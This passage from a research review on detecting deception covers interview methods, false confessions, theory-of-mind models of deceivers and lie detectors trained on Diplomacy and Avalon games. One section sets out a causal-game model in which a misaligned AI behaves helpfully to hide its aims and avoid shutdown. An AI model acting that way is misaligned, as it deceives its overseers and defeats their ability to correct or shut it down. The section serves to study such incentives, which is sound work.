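The liar can also learn from the exchange. She might add an explanation if the interviewer frowns, and a question about the folder reveals that somebody suspects she opened it. The interviewer also has to think of the next question while listening to the answer, so an observer may have more attention for contradictions.

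The expert interviews suggest that participation helps mainly by producing better answers, because students who only watched could also judge accurately when someone else had asked good questions. In the second experiment, 34 students who watched a sample of 36 interviews were right 93.6% of the time. Students who watched recordings from the first experiment averaged 79.1%, and their most common score was 100%.

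### Presuming guilt and getting false confessions

Interviewers can create misleading evidence as well as useful evidence. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2003 experiment in which some participants committed a mock crime and others did not. The researchers led a separate group of participants to expect either guilt or innocence, then had them question these suspects.

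Questioners who expected guilt asked more incriminating questions and pressed harder for a confession. This made suspects sound defensive, and people who later listened to the recordings judged these suspects guilty even when they were innocent. Neither the questioners nor the listeners would have seen any obvious sign of a mistake, because the suspects' behaviour seemed to confirm the suspicion that had caused it.

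The structure of the Reid technique, the most influential method of police interrogation in the United States, creates this risk. The investigator first interviews the suspect to decide whether he is lying, partly from his demeanour. If she concludes that he is, she begins an accusatory interrogation and rejects his denials. An innocent suspect whom she misjudges in the interview therefore faces this interrogation too. The expert in Levine's first experiment was trained in the Reid technique, and his suggestion that cheating for money wouldn't be so bad resembles the technique's practice of making a crime seem more excusable.

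US police may also lie about the evidence, for example by claiming to have found fingerprints that don't exist. In a 1996 experiment, researchers accused innocent participants of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. Without false evidence, 48% signed a confession, compared with 94% when someone claimed to have seen them press the key. A recent meta-analysis cited by Kassin and his colleagues found that false evidence multiplies the odds of a false confession by 2.88 compared with direct questioning. If 5% of innocent people would confess under direct questioning, about 13% would with false evidence.

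In strategic use of evidence, the interviewer withholds real evidence but does not invent any. A bluff falls between withholding evidence and inventing it. For example, an interviewer might say that the laboratory is examining the folder for fingerprints, without claiming that it has found the student's. The bluff is meant to worry only a guilty person, but in several experiments it made innocent participants more likely to confess, apparently because they expected the test to clear them later.

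Pressure can increase the number of confessions while making each one less informative. Meissner, Redlich and colleagues (2014) found in *Accusatorial and information-gathering interrogation methods and their effects* that accusatory questioning produced more true confessions than direct questioning, but also more false ones. If, for example, it raised the confession rate from 40% to 60% among guilty suspects and from 1% to 5% among innocent ones, the likelihood ratio of a confession would fall from 40 to 12. Their results favour an *information-gathering* style, in which the interviewer seeks an account rather than a confession, although the researchers warn that few independent samples were available.

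Levine's two experiments produced no false confessions, but they don't rule out the risk that such questioning causes them. Only 78 of the interviews involved no cheating. If 2% of innocent people confessed falsely under such questioning, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing no false confessions in a sample of that size. The interviews were also very short, whereas in a collection of 125 proven false confessions, the interrogations with a recorded length lasted an average of 16.3 hours.

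Police in England and Wales moved towards information gathering with the PEACE model, introduced in 1992. Officers using it are meant to keep an open mind and test what a suspect says against what they know or can reasonably establish. Kassin and his colleagues recommend such methods, along with video recording entire interviews and requiring police to have evidence against a suspect before interrogating them.

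Late disclosure fits well with these safeguards because it also reduces the risk of contaminating a confession with details the interviewer supplied. An interviewer who has already decided the student is guilty could still misuse the technique by treating every forgotten action as a lie, so she needs to list the innocent explanations before the interview and ask about each one.

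## Modelling what the speaker wants the listener to believe

An interviewer who keeps quiet about the fingerprints on the folder is acting on a guess about what the student believes. She could apply the same reasoning to everything the student says by asking what the student wants her to conclude and why. Several researchers have expressed this reasoning as a program or a set of equations.

### The DAMAS proposal

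The computer scientist Stefan Sarkadi makes the broadest case for interaction-level models. Sarkadi argues that cues are only the observable part of a process that also involves the deceiver's goals, her knowledge and her picture of the target's mind. In the cheating game, for example, the false statement "We didn't cheat" and the true statement "I never got up from my chair" have little in common on the surface, but both are meant to lead the interviewer to conclude that nobody cheated.

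Sarkadi therefore proposes DAMAS, a framework for simulating deception with software agents. Each agent stands for a person or an AI system and has goals, beliefs, and beliefs about what the other agents believe. The framework would also represent the physical setting and the rules of any organisation involved. An investigator could change one condition and rerun the simulation, for instance to see whether a guilty student would still deny touching the folder if she knew about the fingerprints.

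DAMAS is a design rather than a working program. Sarkadi posted the proposal in June 2024, labelled it work in progress and revised it two days later. No journal version appears to have followed.

Its intended users are intelligence analysts, who already have a method for untangling possible deception. In the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Sarkadi credits to Richards Heuer, the analyst lists the rival explanations and compares each with the evidence. For the cheating game, the list might be:

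- The student copied the answers.
- Her partner copied them, and she is covering for him.
- Her partner copied them without her noticing.
- The pair guessed well.

The student's denial fits all four explanations, so it does little to distinguish between them. A run of correct answers to very hard questions is more useful because it fits the last explanation badly. The analyst is looking for evidence that is much more likely under some explanations than others, without calculating likelihood ratios. Listing the explanations first also makes it harder for the analyst to assume guilt and then read all the evidence as confirming it.

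Sarkadi says analysts find the method tedious and mentally demanding, and he wants software to do part of the work. He would combine the method with an approach by Floris Bex, in which the analyst turns each hypothesis into a story and links its parts to evidence. One story might be that the student opened the folder, the pair copied four answers, and they then agreed to deny it. Her fingerprints support the first part and the run of correct answers supports the second, but nothing yet supports the agreement. The analyst prefers the story with the best overall support and can see where it is weakest.

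### Three theories of deception in one framework

DAMAS bases its account of how people deceive on three theories. Its emphasis on what people say in context comes from truth-default theory. The other two theories describe what happens between speaker and listener.

Steven McCornack's *information manipulation theory* (1992) starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice held that listeners expect speakers to be truthful, to give enough information, to stay relevant and to be clear. A speaker can mislead by secretly breaking any of these expectations. The student could do so in four ways:

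| Expectation | What the student might say | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | "Nobody opened the folder." | States a falsehood |
| Enough information | "We talked about the last question." | Leaves out the folder |
| Relevance | "I don't even need the money." | Avoids the question |
| Clarity | "It all got a bit chaotic for a while." | Hides what happened |

In 2014, McCornack and his colleagues published a second version, Information Manipulation Theory 2 (IMT2), which adds an account of how people produce such messages. As Sarkadi describes it, a speaker selects the few pieces of information that will convey a whole meaning to a particular listener, who infers the whole from those parts. Deceivers exploit the gap between the parts and the whole. When the student says that she never got up from her chair, the interviewer infers that the folder stayed where it was.

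*Interpersonal deception theory*, which David Buller and Judee Burgoon set out in 1996, concerns the exchange between liar and listener. On Sarkadi's reading, three things affect whether a liar succeeds: how much the listener trusts her, how skilled a communicator she is, and how much mental effort the lie takes. She leaks more cues when the lie takes more effort and fewer when she is more skilled.

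The two theories conflict on mental effort. According to IMT2, lying is no more demanding than telling the truth, whereas effort is central to interpersonal deception theory. DAMAS would contain elements of both, and Sarkadi does not say which view should take precedence. If modellers could pick whichever view suited the case, the framework could fit both liars who struggled and liars who did not, and neither result would be evidence against it.

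### A deceiver that simulates its listener

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a deceiver and an interrogator and shows how to implement them in a programming language for software agents. The deceiver has its own beliefs, a goal of leading the interrogator to a particular conclusion, and a record of what the interrogator already believes.

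Suppose the deceiver is the student, and she wants the interviewer to conclude that nobody cheated. She knows that the folder was open at some point. She also believes that the interviewer would take a closed folder as proof that nobody cheated. She chooses what to say as follows:

1. Take one possible message, such as "The folder stayed shut", and imagine that the interviewer believes it.
2. Work out what the interviewer would then conclude, given her other beliefs.
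3. If this is the desired conclusion, estimate the chance that the deception will succeed.
4. Send the message if the estimate is high enough. Otherwise try another message, and give up on deceiving if none qualifies.

This procedure selects messages by their effect, not by whether they are true. If a true statement would lead the interviewer to the same false conclusion, the student could choose that instead. The program can therefore produce a palter as easily as a lie, which is an advantage over a detector that looks only for falsehoods.

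The estimate in the third step is a product of three numbers:

Chance of success = trust × skill × confidence

Trust is how much the interviewer trusts the student. Skill is the student's ability to read that trust, and confidence is how sure she is about what the interviewer believes. In the researchers' worked example, these are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, and their product is about 0.26. A "reckless" deceiver lies if the product is at least 0.25, so it would lie here. A "cautious" one needs at least 0.75, so it would tell the truth. If all three values were equal, each would have to be about 0.91 to reach that threshold.

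The interviewer has a threshold too. A "credulous" interviewer believes a statement if her trust is at least 0.25, and a "sceptical" one only if it is at least 0.75. Below the threshold, she believes the opposite of what she hears. When a cautious deceiver with an estimate of 0.26 meets a sceptic whose trust is 0.4, the deceiver truthfully says that the folder was open. The sceptic decides that it stayed shut and concludes that nobody cheated, as the deceiver had wanted.

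Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception and warn that sceptics can be misled by their own distrust. But the example doesn't fit the cheating game well, because no sensible interviewer would treat an admission as evidence of innocence. A guilty student has good reason to deny opening the folder, so an admission is credible even from someone the interviewer distrusts. The simulated interviewer's verdict doesn't reflect this because it depends only on her trust and her threshold, not on what the student wants.

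The program is therefore a fuller model of deceiving than of detecting. It also assumes that the target is not already aware of the conclusion the deceiver wants her to reach. That assumption suits a swindler approaching a stranger, but not an interview about cheating, where the interviewer knows what a guilty student would like her to think. The researchers assumed values for trust, skill and confidence rather than measuring them, and left calculating them to other work.

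### An arms race between deceivers and investigators

A detector that represented the deceiver's goals would give the deceiver a reason to think further ahead. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (Sarkadi, 2023) studies this in an evolutionary simulation where some agents deceive and others investigate. The agents differ in how many levels of theory of mind they use. A student who thinks about what the interviewer believes uses one level, and an interviewer who thinks about what the student expects her to believe uses two.

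Investigators came to dominate deceivers only when they reasoned one level higher than the deceivers did. This created a cycle in which each side's success favoured deeper reasoning on the other. Extra levels of reasoning affected deceivers and investigators differently, and the outcome also depended on population size and social learning.

The cycle is a good reason to doubt that any fixed detector of this kind would keep working against opponents who can adapt. It offers less practical guidance than it seems to, because an investigator cannot directly know how many levels a suspect is using, and one who overestimates may mistake a plain answer for a double bluff. The benefit of each level in a simulation also depends on the payoffs the designer chose.

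In principle, the levels never end. The student knows that the interviewer knows that she knows about the folder, and so on. Sarkadi points out that people cannot reason like this for long, and that a deceiver may do better to exploit something the target has never thought about than to add another level. For example, a student who knew of a second copy of the answers would have little to fear from an interviewer focused on the folder.

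### Lying as a bet on what the listener will accept

*Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) handles the levels more precisely by modelling a game in which a sender sees the true state of the world, *k*, and reports a state, *r*, which may be false. The receiver either accepts the report or challenges it. A bigger lie earns the sender more if the receiver accepts it, but the receiver is more likely to challenge it. The receiver wants to catch lies without accusing honest senders.

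The value to the receiver of challenging a report is proportional to a sum over all the possible true states:

Value of challenging *r* ∝ Σ *U*(challenge, *r*, *k*) × P(*r* | *k*) × P(*k*)

*U* is the receiver's gain or loss from challenging, P(*r* | *k*) is her estimate of the probability that this sender would report *r* after seeing *k*, and P(*k*) is how common that state is.

In an invented example, a player tosses a coin ten times in private, is paid for every head she reports, and reports nine. A fair coin gives exactly nine heads about 1% of the time. If a fifth of players lie, and a tenth of the liars claim nine heads, the probability that this report is a lie is about 72%. If a false accusation costs the listener twice as much as catching a liar earns her, she should challenge any report whose probability of being a lie exceeds 67%, including this one. If the coin were weighted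 to land heads 90% of the time, nine heads would be common, the probability of a lie would be only 6%, and the listener should let the report pass.

The sender does a matching calculation:

Value of reporting *r* ∝ *U*(*r* accepted) × P(accept | *r*) + *U*(*r* challenged) × P(challenge | *r*)

Here, *U* is the sender's payoff in each case. A liar who expects listeners to challenge a claim of nine heads might claim seven. Each equation depends on the answer to the other, since what the sender should say depends on what the receiver will challenge, and vice versa. Repeating the two calculations usually leads to a stable answer when people are cooperating, but it may cycle when they are opponents. For example, if listeners start challenging claims of seven and stop challenging claims of nine, liars can go back to claiming nine.

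Oey and colleagues stop the circling with an idea from behavioural economics. Each player treats the opponent as a mixture of people who reason to different depths, with proportions that follow a Poisson distribution. If the average depth is one step, about 37% of opponents don't reason about the other player, 37% reason one step ahead, 18% two steps and 8% three or more. The player then chooses the best response to this mixture. The weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that modellers usually tune the average depth until the results resemble human behaviour, without independently checking how deeply people reason.

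In the first experiment, people adjusted the size of their lies and chose which reports to challenge based on the players' goals and how common each outcome was. The second experiment gave senders and receivers different beliefs about the world. Senders tailored their lies to what the receiver believed, even when they knew the receiver was wrong.

These results count against two simpler explanations. One is that people lie modestly because large lies make them uncomfortable, but then they would add a little to the truth regardless of what the listener finds plausible. The other is that liars think listeners challenge at random, which would lead them to always tell the biggest lie available. The second experiment gives stronger evidence than the first, because a sender who relied only on her own sense of plausibility would have had no reason to adapt. The results don't establish whether such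 reasoning lets listeners catch most liars, since a liar who reasons well will choose a report that honest people also make.

In other experiments that Oey and colleagues describe, senders who could choose how to deceive generally preferred misleading statements to outright lies. When the receiver was suspicious, they switched to saying something uninformative. Suspicion may therefore make deception harder to detect by removing the statements that a listener would have tested.

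*A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021) applies the same reasoning directly to messages. Its simulated agents lie by taking what they think the receiver already believes and shifting it slightly in the direction they want. A "smart" receiver estimates both what the speaker really believes about the topic and what the speaker wants the receiver to believe. It measures how far the message is from each estimate using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions. If the message is closer to the second estimate, the resulting likelihood ratio favours lying. The receiver then multiplies this ratio by the evidence that less sophisticated agents use.

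This comes close to a direct test of what the speaker wants the listener to believe, but it depends on knowing how the lies are produced. The researchers note that special strategies could evade or even exploit the detector. An honest speaker may also want the listener to believe exactly what she believes, in which case the two guesses match and comparing them provides no information.

### Incentives to deceive in causal games

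All these models represent beliefs, but it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an incentive to deceive without mentioning beliefs. Ward and colleagues represent a game as a diagram of who can observe and influence what, and ask how the target's decision would change if she could see the truth.

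In the main example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned, meaning that it shares the human's aims, or misaligned. Only the AI knows which it is. It chooses whether to help people, and the human then chooses whether to shut it down. An aligned AI earns 1 point for helping and loses 1 for refusing, and these payoffs are reversed for a misaligned AI. Either kind also gains 10 points if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. The human gains 1 point for keeping an aligned AI on or shutting down a misaligned one, and loses 1 otherwise.

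Suppose the human shuts down every AI that refuses to help. A misaligned AI then scores 9 by helping (−1 + 10) and −9 by refusing (1 − 10). Both kinds of AI therefore help, and the human never shuts either down. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

The AI has an incentive to deceive the human about its aims if three conditions hold:

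- The AI's strategy affects the human's decision. If a misaligned AI naively refused to help, the human would shut down half of the AIs she met instead of none.
- The strategy works only by affecting what the human can tell about the AI. If she could observe its aims directly, she would ignore its behaviour.
- The human acts differently from how she would if she could observe its aims. She keeps every AI on, when she would want to shut down half of them.

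All three hold in this game. On average the human scores 0, and she would score 1 if she could see which AI she had.

The definition can help a system's designer identify a situation that rewards deception before anyone has been deceived, but it does not help the human decide whether her AI is aligned. Aligned and misaligned AIs both help, so helpful behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she needs other evidence. Ward and colleagues prove that nobody has an incentive to deceive a target about something the target always observes directly. This is a reason to look for ways to inspect the AI's aims rather than study its conduct.

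This definition is also broader than the ordinary one, because it covers an AI that denies someone access to information the AI doesn't have either. Such an AI may keep a person ignorant, but it is not trying to spread something it believes to be false.

### Who sabotaged the mission?

A small hidden-role game shows both the strength and the main weakness of this reasoning. Two of the four players, A to D, are saboteurs, and each knows who the other is. The honest players don't know who the saboteurs are. A mission fails whenever at least one saboteur takes part. A and B go on a mission, and it fails.

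Before the mission, each player had a 50% chance of being a saboteur. There were six equally likely pairs of saboteurs, and the mission's failure rules out C and D as the pair. A belongs to three of the remaining five pairs, so ordinary context-based reasoning raises the probability that A is a saboteur to 60%.

A now accuses B. An honest A knows that B must have sabotaged the mission, so suppose that she says so 90% of the time. If A is a saboteur and B is honest, A might want to shift the blame, but doing so draws attention, so suppose that she accuses B 50% of the time. If both are saboteurs, A seldom wants to expose her partner and accuses him 10% of the time. Multiplying these figures by the probability of each pair gives:

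| Saboteurs | Probability after the failed mission | Chance that A accuses B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20% | 10% | 0.02 |
| A and C | 20% | 50% | 0.10 |
| A and D | 20% | 50% | 0.10 |
| B and C | 20% | 90% | 0.18 |
| B and D | 20% | 90% | 0.18 |

The products add up to 0.58. The three pairs that include A account for 0.22 of this, so the probability that A is a saboteur is 0.22/0.58, or 38%. Her accusation has made her look more honest, although C and D have no evidence that it is true and have ignored how she sounded when she made it.

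If A had not accused B, the same calculation would put A at 90%. An honest A would almost certainly have worked out that B was guilty, so her silence needs explaining. A detector that scores statements would have nothing to score, which is the strongest argument for modelling the players' goals.

Saboteurs can do the same calculation. If they realise that making accusations looks honest, those with honest partners on the mission might raise their rate of accusation from 50% to 90%. A's accusation would then lower the probability that A is a saboteur only to 51%, but an observer who had not noticed the change would still put it at 38%.

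| How often saboteurs accuse an honest B | How often they accuse a guilty B | A's probability after accusing | A's probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| 90% | 10% | 51% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |

The middle row is not stable either, because when A and B are both saboteurs, A would do better to accuse her own partner. Silence leaves each at 85%, while an accusation lowers both to 51%. Once saboteurs accuse everyone as often as honest players do, an accusation is no longer evidence, and A is back at 60%, as in the last row. The failed mission is then the only evidence left, because saboteurs cannot remove it by changing what they say.

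### How well the argument holds up

Sarkadi's central claim describes deception well. People choose misleading statements for their effect on a listener, and the palter and the saboteur's silence are hard to explain otherwise. But a detector that tries to reconstruct the whole process won't necessarily be more accurate than one that uses a few facts.

No one has measured DAMAS's accuracy. Its main purpose is arguably to help analysts explain deception, but better explanations should eventually lead to better verdicts, and someone would have to test whether they do. The closest evidence comes from the Swedish police trainees who learned to use evidence strategically, whom Sarkadi cites as an example of what he calls counter-deception. Their high accuracy suggests that it helps to think about what a suspect believes the interviewer knows. But without real evidence, they could not have used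 their guesses about the suspect's beliefs to expose lies.

Language models that received passages on interpersonal deception theory performed poorly, but this does not settle the matter either, because Markowitz and Levine did not build anything that tracked what each person wanted and believed as the interview went on.

A more serious problem is that the results depend on assumptions about goals and habits. The rules of the hidden-role game fix what each side wants, but the probabilities were invented. If honest players dislike confrontation and accuse a guilty partner only 50% of the time instead of 90%, and the other figures stay the same, the probability that A is guilty becomes 52% instead of 38% when she accuses, and 66% instead of 90% when she stays silent. Much of the apparent evidence of guilt came from an assumption about how outspoken honest people are.

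Real goals are harder to identify. The student may want money, or to protect her partner, or to get home. If the modeller chooses a goal after hearing the answer, almost any answer will look like part of a plan. A denial would protect the student, a partial admission would make her seem credible, and a full confession would protect someone else. A simulation would also reproduce the suspicions of whoever specified its agents, although Sarkadi hopes that DAMAS could make intelligence analysis free of bias. To guard against this, a modeller could fix the goals and probabilities before seeing the statement, model honest speakers as carefully as liars, and test the verdicts on cases where the truth is known.

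Researchers also don't agree on what it would mean for a machine to have theory of mind. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) describe a wide gap between scientists and engineers on this question in *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of workshop papers that Sarkadi helped edit. A detector might need only a table of probable goals and beliefs, as in the hidden-role game. If it needs something closer to human social understanding, a framework that combines existing techniques may not be enough.

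The computation required limits even the simpler version. The 2019 program considers two possible messages, whereas a person in an interview can say anything. Four players with two saboteurs have six possible arrangements, but ten players with four saboteurs have 210. If each of those ten players has a best guess about the saboteurs, there are about 10²³ possible combinations of guesses, not counting guesses about other players' guesses. Programs can reduce the computation by considering only the most likely possibilities. People presumably do something similar, since Oey and colleagues describe reasoning about other minds as demanding for them as well. The risk is that a deceiver will choose a plan the detector has discarded as too unlikely.

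## Detecting deception across whole conversations and games

Board games make it easier to model what a speaker wants. The rules define winning and limit what each player can do, so a program has far fewer possibilities to consider than in a police interview. Players also talk at length and have good reasons to mislead one another. Researchers have therefore used games to test whether a detector does better when it has more information than the words of a single message.

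### Why games make useful tests

Games provide unusually good ground truth. In a hidden-role game, each player receives a secret role at the start, so researchers know who has to deceive. In a negotiation game, researchers can ask players to mark each message as true or a lie when sending it. Both methods are more reliable than inferring a lie from a court verdict.

But these labels don't all record the same thing. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of the negotiation game Diplomacy, distinguishes lies from broken commitments. A player who promises to support an ally and then sends her army elsewhere may have lied, but she may also have changed her mind or typed the wrong order. She could also claim to have typed the wrong order to cover up a betrayal. Some of the best players deceive without writing anything untrue. Labeling players by their secret role differs from labeling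 lies or broken commitments, because a saboteur can tell the truth for a whole round.

Games also differ from ordinary life because players expect deceit and aren't punished for it. They may therefore be more comfortable lying and more suspicious of others than they would be at work or at home.

### Lies and betrayal in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a war game for seven players, each of whom runs a country on a map of Europe. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their orders simultaneously. They don't have to keep their promises, so an ally's offer of help may be a trap.

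In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), Vlad Niculae and colleagues looked for features of friendly conversation between two allies that predicted whether, and when, one would betray the other. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Should I Trust You?* that the language did change before a betrayal. This change is still a cue, but it depends on how a conversation develops, so a detector could not find it in one message. It also predicts betrayal rather than detecting lies, since an ally who later attacks may have been sincere earlier.

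In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues collected 17,289 private messages from 12 complete games. Senders recorded whether each message was a lie, and receivers recorded whether they believed it. Senders marked only 842 messages, about 5%, as lies. This low rate, even in a game famous for treachery, fits Levine's argument that most communication is honest. It also makes overall accuracy useless as a score, because a detector that labeled every message honest would be right about 95% of the time.

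*LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), a study of language models as lie detectors, includes an example of why context matters. Two players, England and France, have agreed to keep their fleets out of the English Channel. France then mentions that Germany wanted France to attack England, and England replies that Germany has been acting strangely. A language model's commentary calls France's message a lie, on the grounds that France itself wanted to attack and was shifting the blame. The wording alone doesn't show this, because an honest player could have sent the same message.

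The Peskov data would let a detector use such information. Each message comes with its place in the conversation, the season of the game and the players' scores, according to *PU-Lie* (2025), which describes a later detector. Some evidence suggests that this kind of history is informative. In *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (2023), adding the changing relationships between Diplomacy players improved predictions of the outcomes of their exchanges, although the study did not predict lies.

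### Offers that are too good to be true

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried a different kind of context with their detector, CTRL-D. It takes one message at a time and compares the sender's proposal with what would happen if the recipient agreed. The only history it needs is the board position, which results from all the earlier moves.

CTRL-D first translates the message into a list of proposed moves. It then uses part of Cicero, a program from Meta that plays Diplomacy at a human level, to estimate each player's prospects under different combinations of moves. Suppose Austria asks Italy to move an army and promises to help. The numbers below are invented ratings of each player's prospects.

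| Italy | Austria | Italy's prospects | Austria's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Keeps its promise | 30 | 22 |
| Follows its own plan | Keeps its promise | 22 | 19 |
| Agrees | Breaks its promise | 12 | 28 |
| Follows its own plan | Breaks its promise | 19 | 20 |

CTRL-D calculates three differences:

- *Bait* is what Italy expects to gain by agreeing, assuming that Austria is honest: 30 − 22 = 8.
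- *Switch* is what Italy loses if it agrees and Austria breaks its promise: 30 − 12 = 18.
- *Edge* is what a treacherous Austria gains from Italy's agreement: 28 − 20 = 8.

High values mean that the offer is attractive, trusting it is risky, and the sender would profit from a betrayal. A small neural network combines the three numbers with an embedding of the message to determine whether to flag it.

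Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from the Peskov data, 80 of which were lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Its *precision*, the share of flagged messages that are lies, was therefore 0.95. Its *recall*, which is the same as lie accuracy, was 19 out of 80, or 0.238. Researchers often combine the two in a single score, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

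F1 is 1 only when precision and recall are both perfect, and it stays low if either is poor. CTRL-D's F1 is 0.38. The table compares CTRL-D with other detectors, including two that use Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The last row is a baseline program that flags everything.

| Detector | What it received besides the message | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, asked for a verdict | The board and the sender's likely moves | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
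| Llama, checking promises against likely moves | The sender's likely moves | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| Peskov's neural network | The conversation and the balance of power | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.207 |
| CTRL-D | Bait, switch and edge | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |
| CTRL-D, moves corrected by hand | Bait, switch and edge | 0.960 | 0.300 | 0.457 |
| Flagging every message | Nothing | 0.080 | 1.000 | 0.148 |

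The context did not help Llama much. When asked for a verdict, it flagged 55% of the lies but also 45% of the truthful messages, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. It tended to treat any difference between a proposal and Cicero's predicted moves as a sign of deceit, although a Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable moves. CTRL-D used the same Cicero program more usefully, to work out who would gain and who would lose.

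Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 named no explicit moves, so it had no proposal to evaluate. In one such lie from the data, Italy reminds another player of their friendship and claims to believe that all its messages have been true. If all the lies that CTRL-D caught named moves, it caught 19 of the 39 that did, and 24 of the 39 after people corrected its translations.

The detector's one false alarm came when Germany asked Russia to make certain moves and promised not to interfere. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. Bait, switch and edge measure whether a betrayal would benefit the sender, so a detector that relies on them can wrongly flag a sender who has a motive to betray but no plan to do so.

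The precision of 95% is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 flagged messages, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75%. Lies made up 8% of the test messages but 5% of the whole collection, and at 5% the same error rates would give a precision of about 92%. The training and test messages came from the same 12 games, so the network may have learned something about these particular players. The table doesn't include a version of CTRL-D without its three numbers, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from them.

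Wongkamjan and colleagues then applied CTRL-D to a much larger collection of games between people and Cicero. These games had no labels for lies, so reviewers compared the promises in flagged messages with the senders' final orders. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of the messages, and the reviewers confirmed 73% of those flags. The version of Llama that checked promises flagged 6.6%, and the reviewers confirmed 28% of those. Reviewers cannot always tell from a broken promise alone whether the sender lied or changed plans, so the confirmed flags may include honest messages.

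### A corpus of scripted saboteurs

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to an interaction-level model in *AVCORP*. They trained a language model to state what each speaker believes and, for the main suspects, what the speaker wants the listener to believe. They used a simplified version of Avalon, a hidden-role game like the one in the earlier calculation.

Two of the five players are saboteurs, and each knows who the other is. In each round, a leader chooses two or three players for a quest, and each of them secretly plays a pass or fail card. A single fail card makes the quest fail. Honest players always pass, while saboteurs may pass to avoid suspicion. The players then discuss the result, and the game ends after three successes or three failures. One of the honest players, the Investigator, has to identify the two saboteurs among the other four players.

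Most of these games had no human players. Saad and colleagues used a program to set the roles, teams, votes and quest results for 250 games, a few of which kept human annotations from an earlier version. They assigned each speaker a tactic and a level of skill, then had two language models write statements to match. A third model picked the better version of each discussion.

The 37 tactics come from information manipulation theory, interpersonal deception theory, truth-default theory and philosophical work on lying. They differ in how a statement treats the facts and in what the speaker hopes to achieve. The table gives one example for each side.

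| Treatment of the facts | Honest players | Saboteurs |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Sharing evidence | Distracting people with accurate but irrelevant details |
| Selective | Admitting uncertainty | Mentioning only favourable evidence |
| Careless | Explaining too much | Using jargon to seem credible |
| Contrary to fact | Making an honest mistake | Making others doubt their memory |

Both sides can use another nine tactics, such as deflecting blame. Only 122 of the 1,610 statements that use a tactic reserved for saboteurs are false, so the corpus mainly tests the detection of statements that mislead without being false.

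Each of the 1,000 rounds also has a *reasoning trace*, a structured record of what the Investigator might think. For every other player, the trace gives the best honest explanation and the best guilty one, a level of suspicion, and a guess about what the player believes. If suspicion is strong, the trace also includes a guess about what the player wants others to believe. It ends with something for the Investigator to say and a list of suspects.

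In one game, a two-person quest fails and one team member accuses the other, who deflects. According to the trace, the accused player is the chief suspect and seems to be counting on the ambiguity to delay an accusation. Sarkadi wants detectors to reason this way, but an honest player might deflect just as vaguely.

GPT-5.4 wrote two traces for each round without knowing the roles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between them. Its instructions were to prefer the trace closer to the truth when both met all the quality criteria, which happened 79% of the time. By the end of the games, the chosen traces named exactly the right pair in 233 of 250 cases. The instruction could have inflated that figure, but two people who did not know the roles chose the same trace as Claude in 96 and 97 of 100 cases.

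### How the trained detectors performed

Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 225 of the games and kept 25 for testing. The model first learned to imitate the chosen traces. In a second stage, it wrote 16 answers for each round, and a scoring program rewarded the better ones. One version learned only the traces, and another also learned to name each speaker's tactic.

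For each round, the detector received the current discussion, the quest history for that round and the previous two, and its own traces from the previous two rounds. It did not receive the earlier discussions, so those traces were its only record of them.

The table shows how well each detector identified the saboteurs at the end of the test games. Precision is the share of the players it named who were saboteurs, and recall is the share of saboteurs it named.

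| Detector | Named exactly the right pair | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained Qwen3-8B | 18 of 25 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 25 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 of 25 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 of 25 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 25 | 0.62 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, same prompt | 12 of 25 | 0.72 |
| Chosen reasoning traces | 23 of 25 | 0.96 |
| Naming all four candidates | 0 of 25 | 0.67 |
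| Naming two at random | About 4 of 25 | 0.50 |

The small model's performance is impressive for its size, as it matched Claude Opus 5.5 and beat three other leading models. However, it had the advantage of training on 225 games from the same generator, which the others had not. With 25 games, an observed success rate of 72% is compatible with a true rate of about 51% to 88%, so the order of the top few models could easily change. The small model was also the best of four training configurations on these same games, and Saad and colleagues trained that configuration only once. Claude is slightly ahead when the score covers every round instead of just the last, with an F1 of 0.80 compared with 0.78.

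F1 is misleading for some of the other detectors. A program that accuses everyone has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67 even though it never solves a game. The first training rewards used F1 and led to a mild form of this over-accusation. The second stage of training with those rewards raised the trace-only version's average F1 from 0.70 to 0.78, but the share of games it solved fell from 36% to 33% because it named about three suspects per round when there were only two saboteurs. After the researchers revised the rewards to check whether saboteurs received more suspicion than honest players, the same version solved 64% of games.

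### What the detector may have learned

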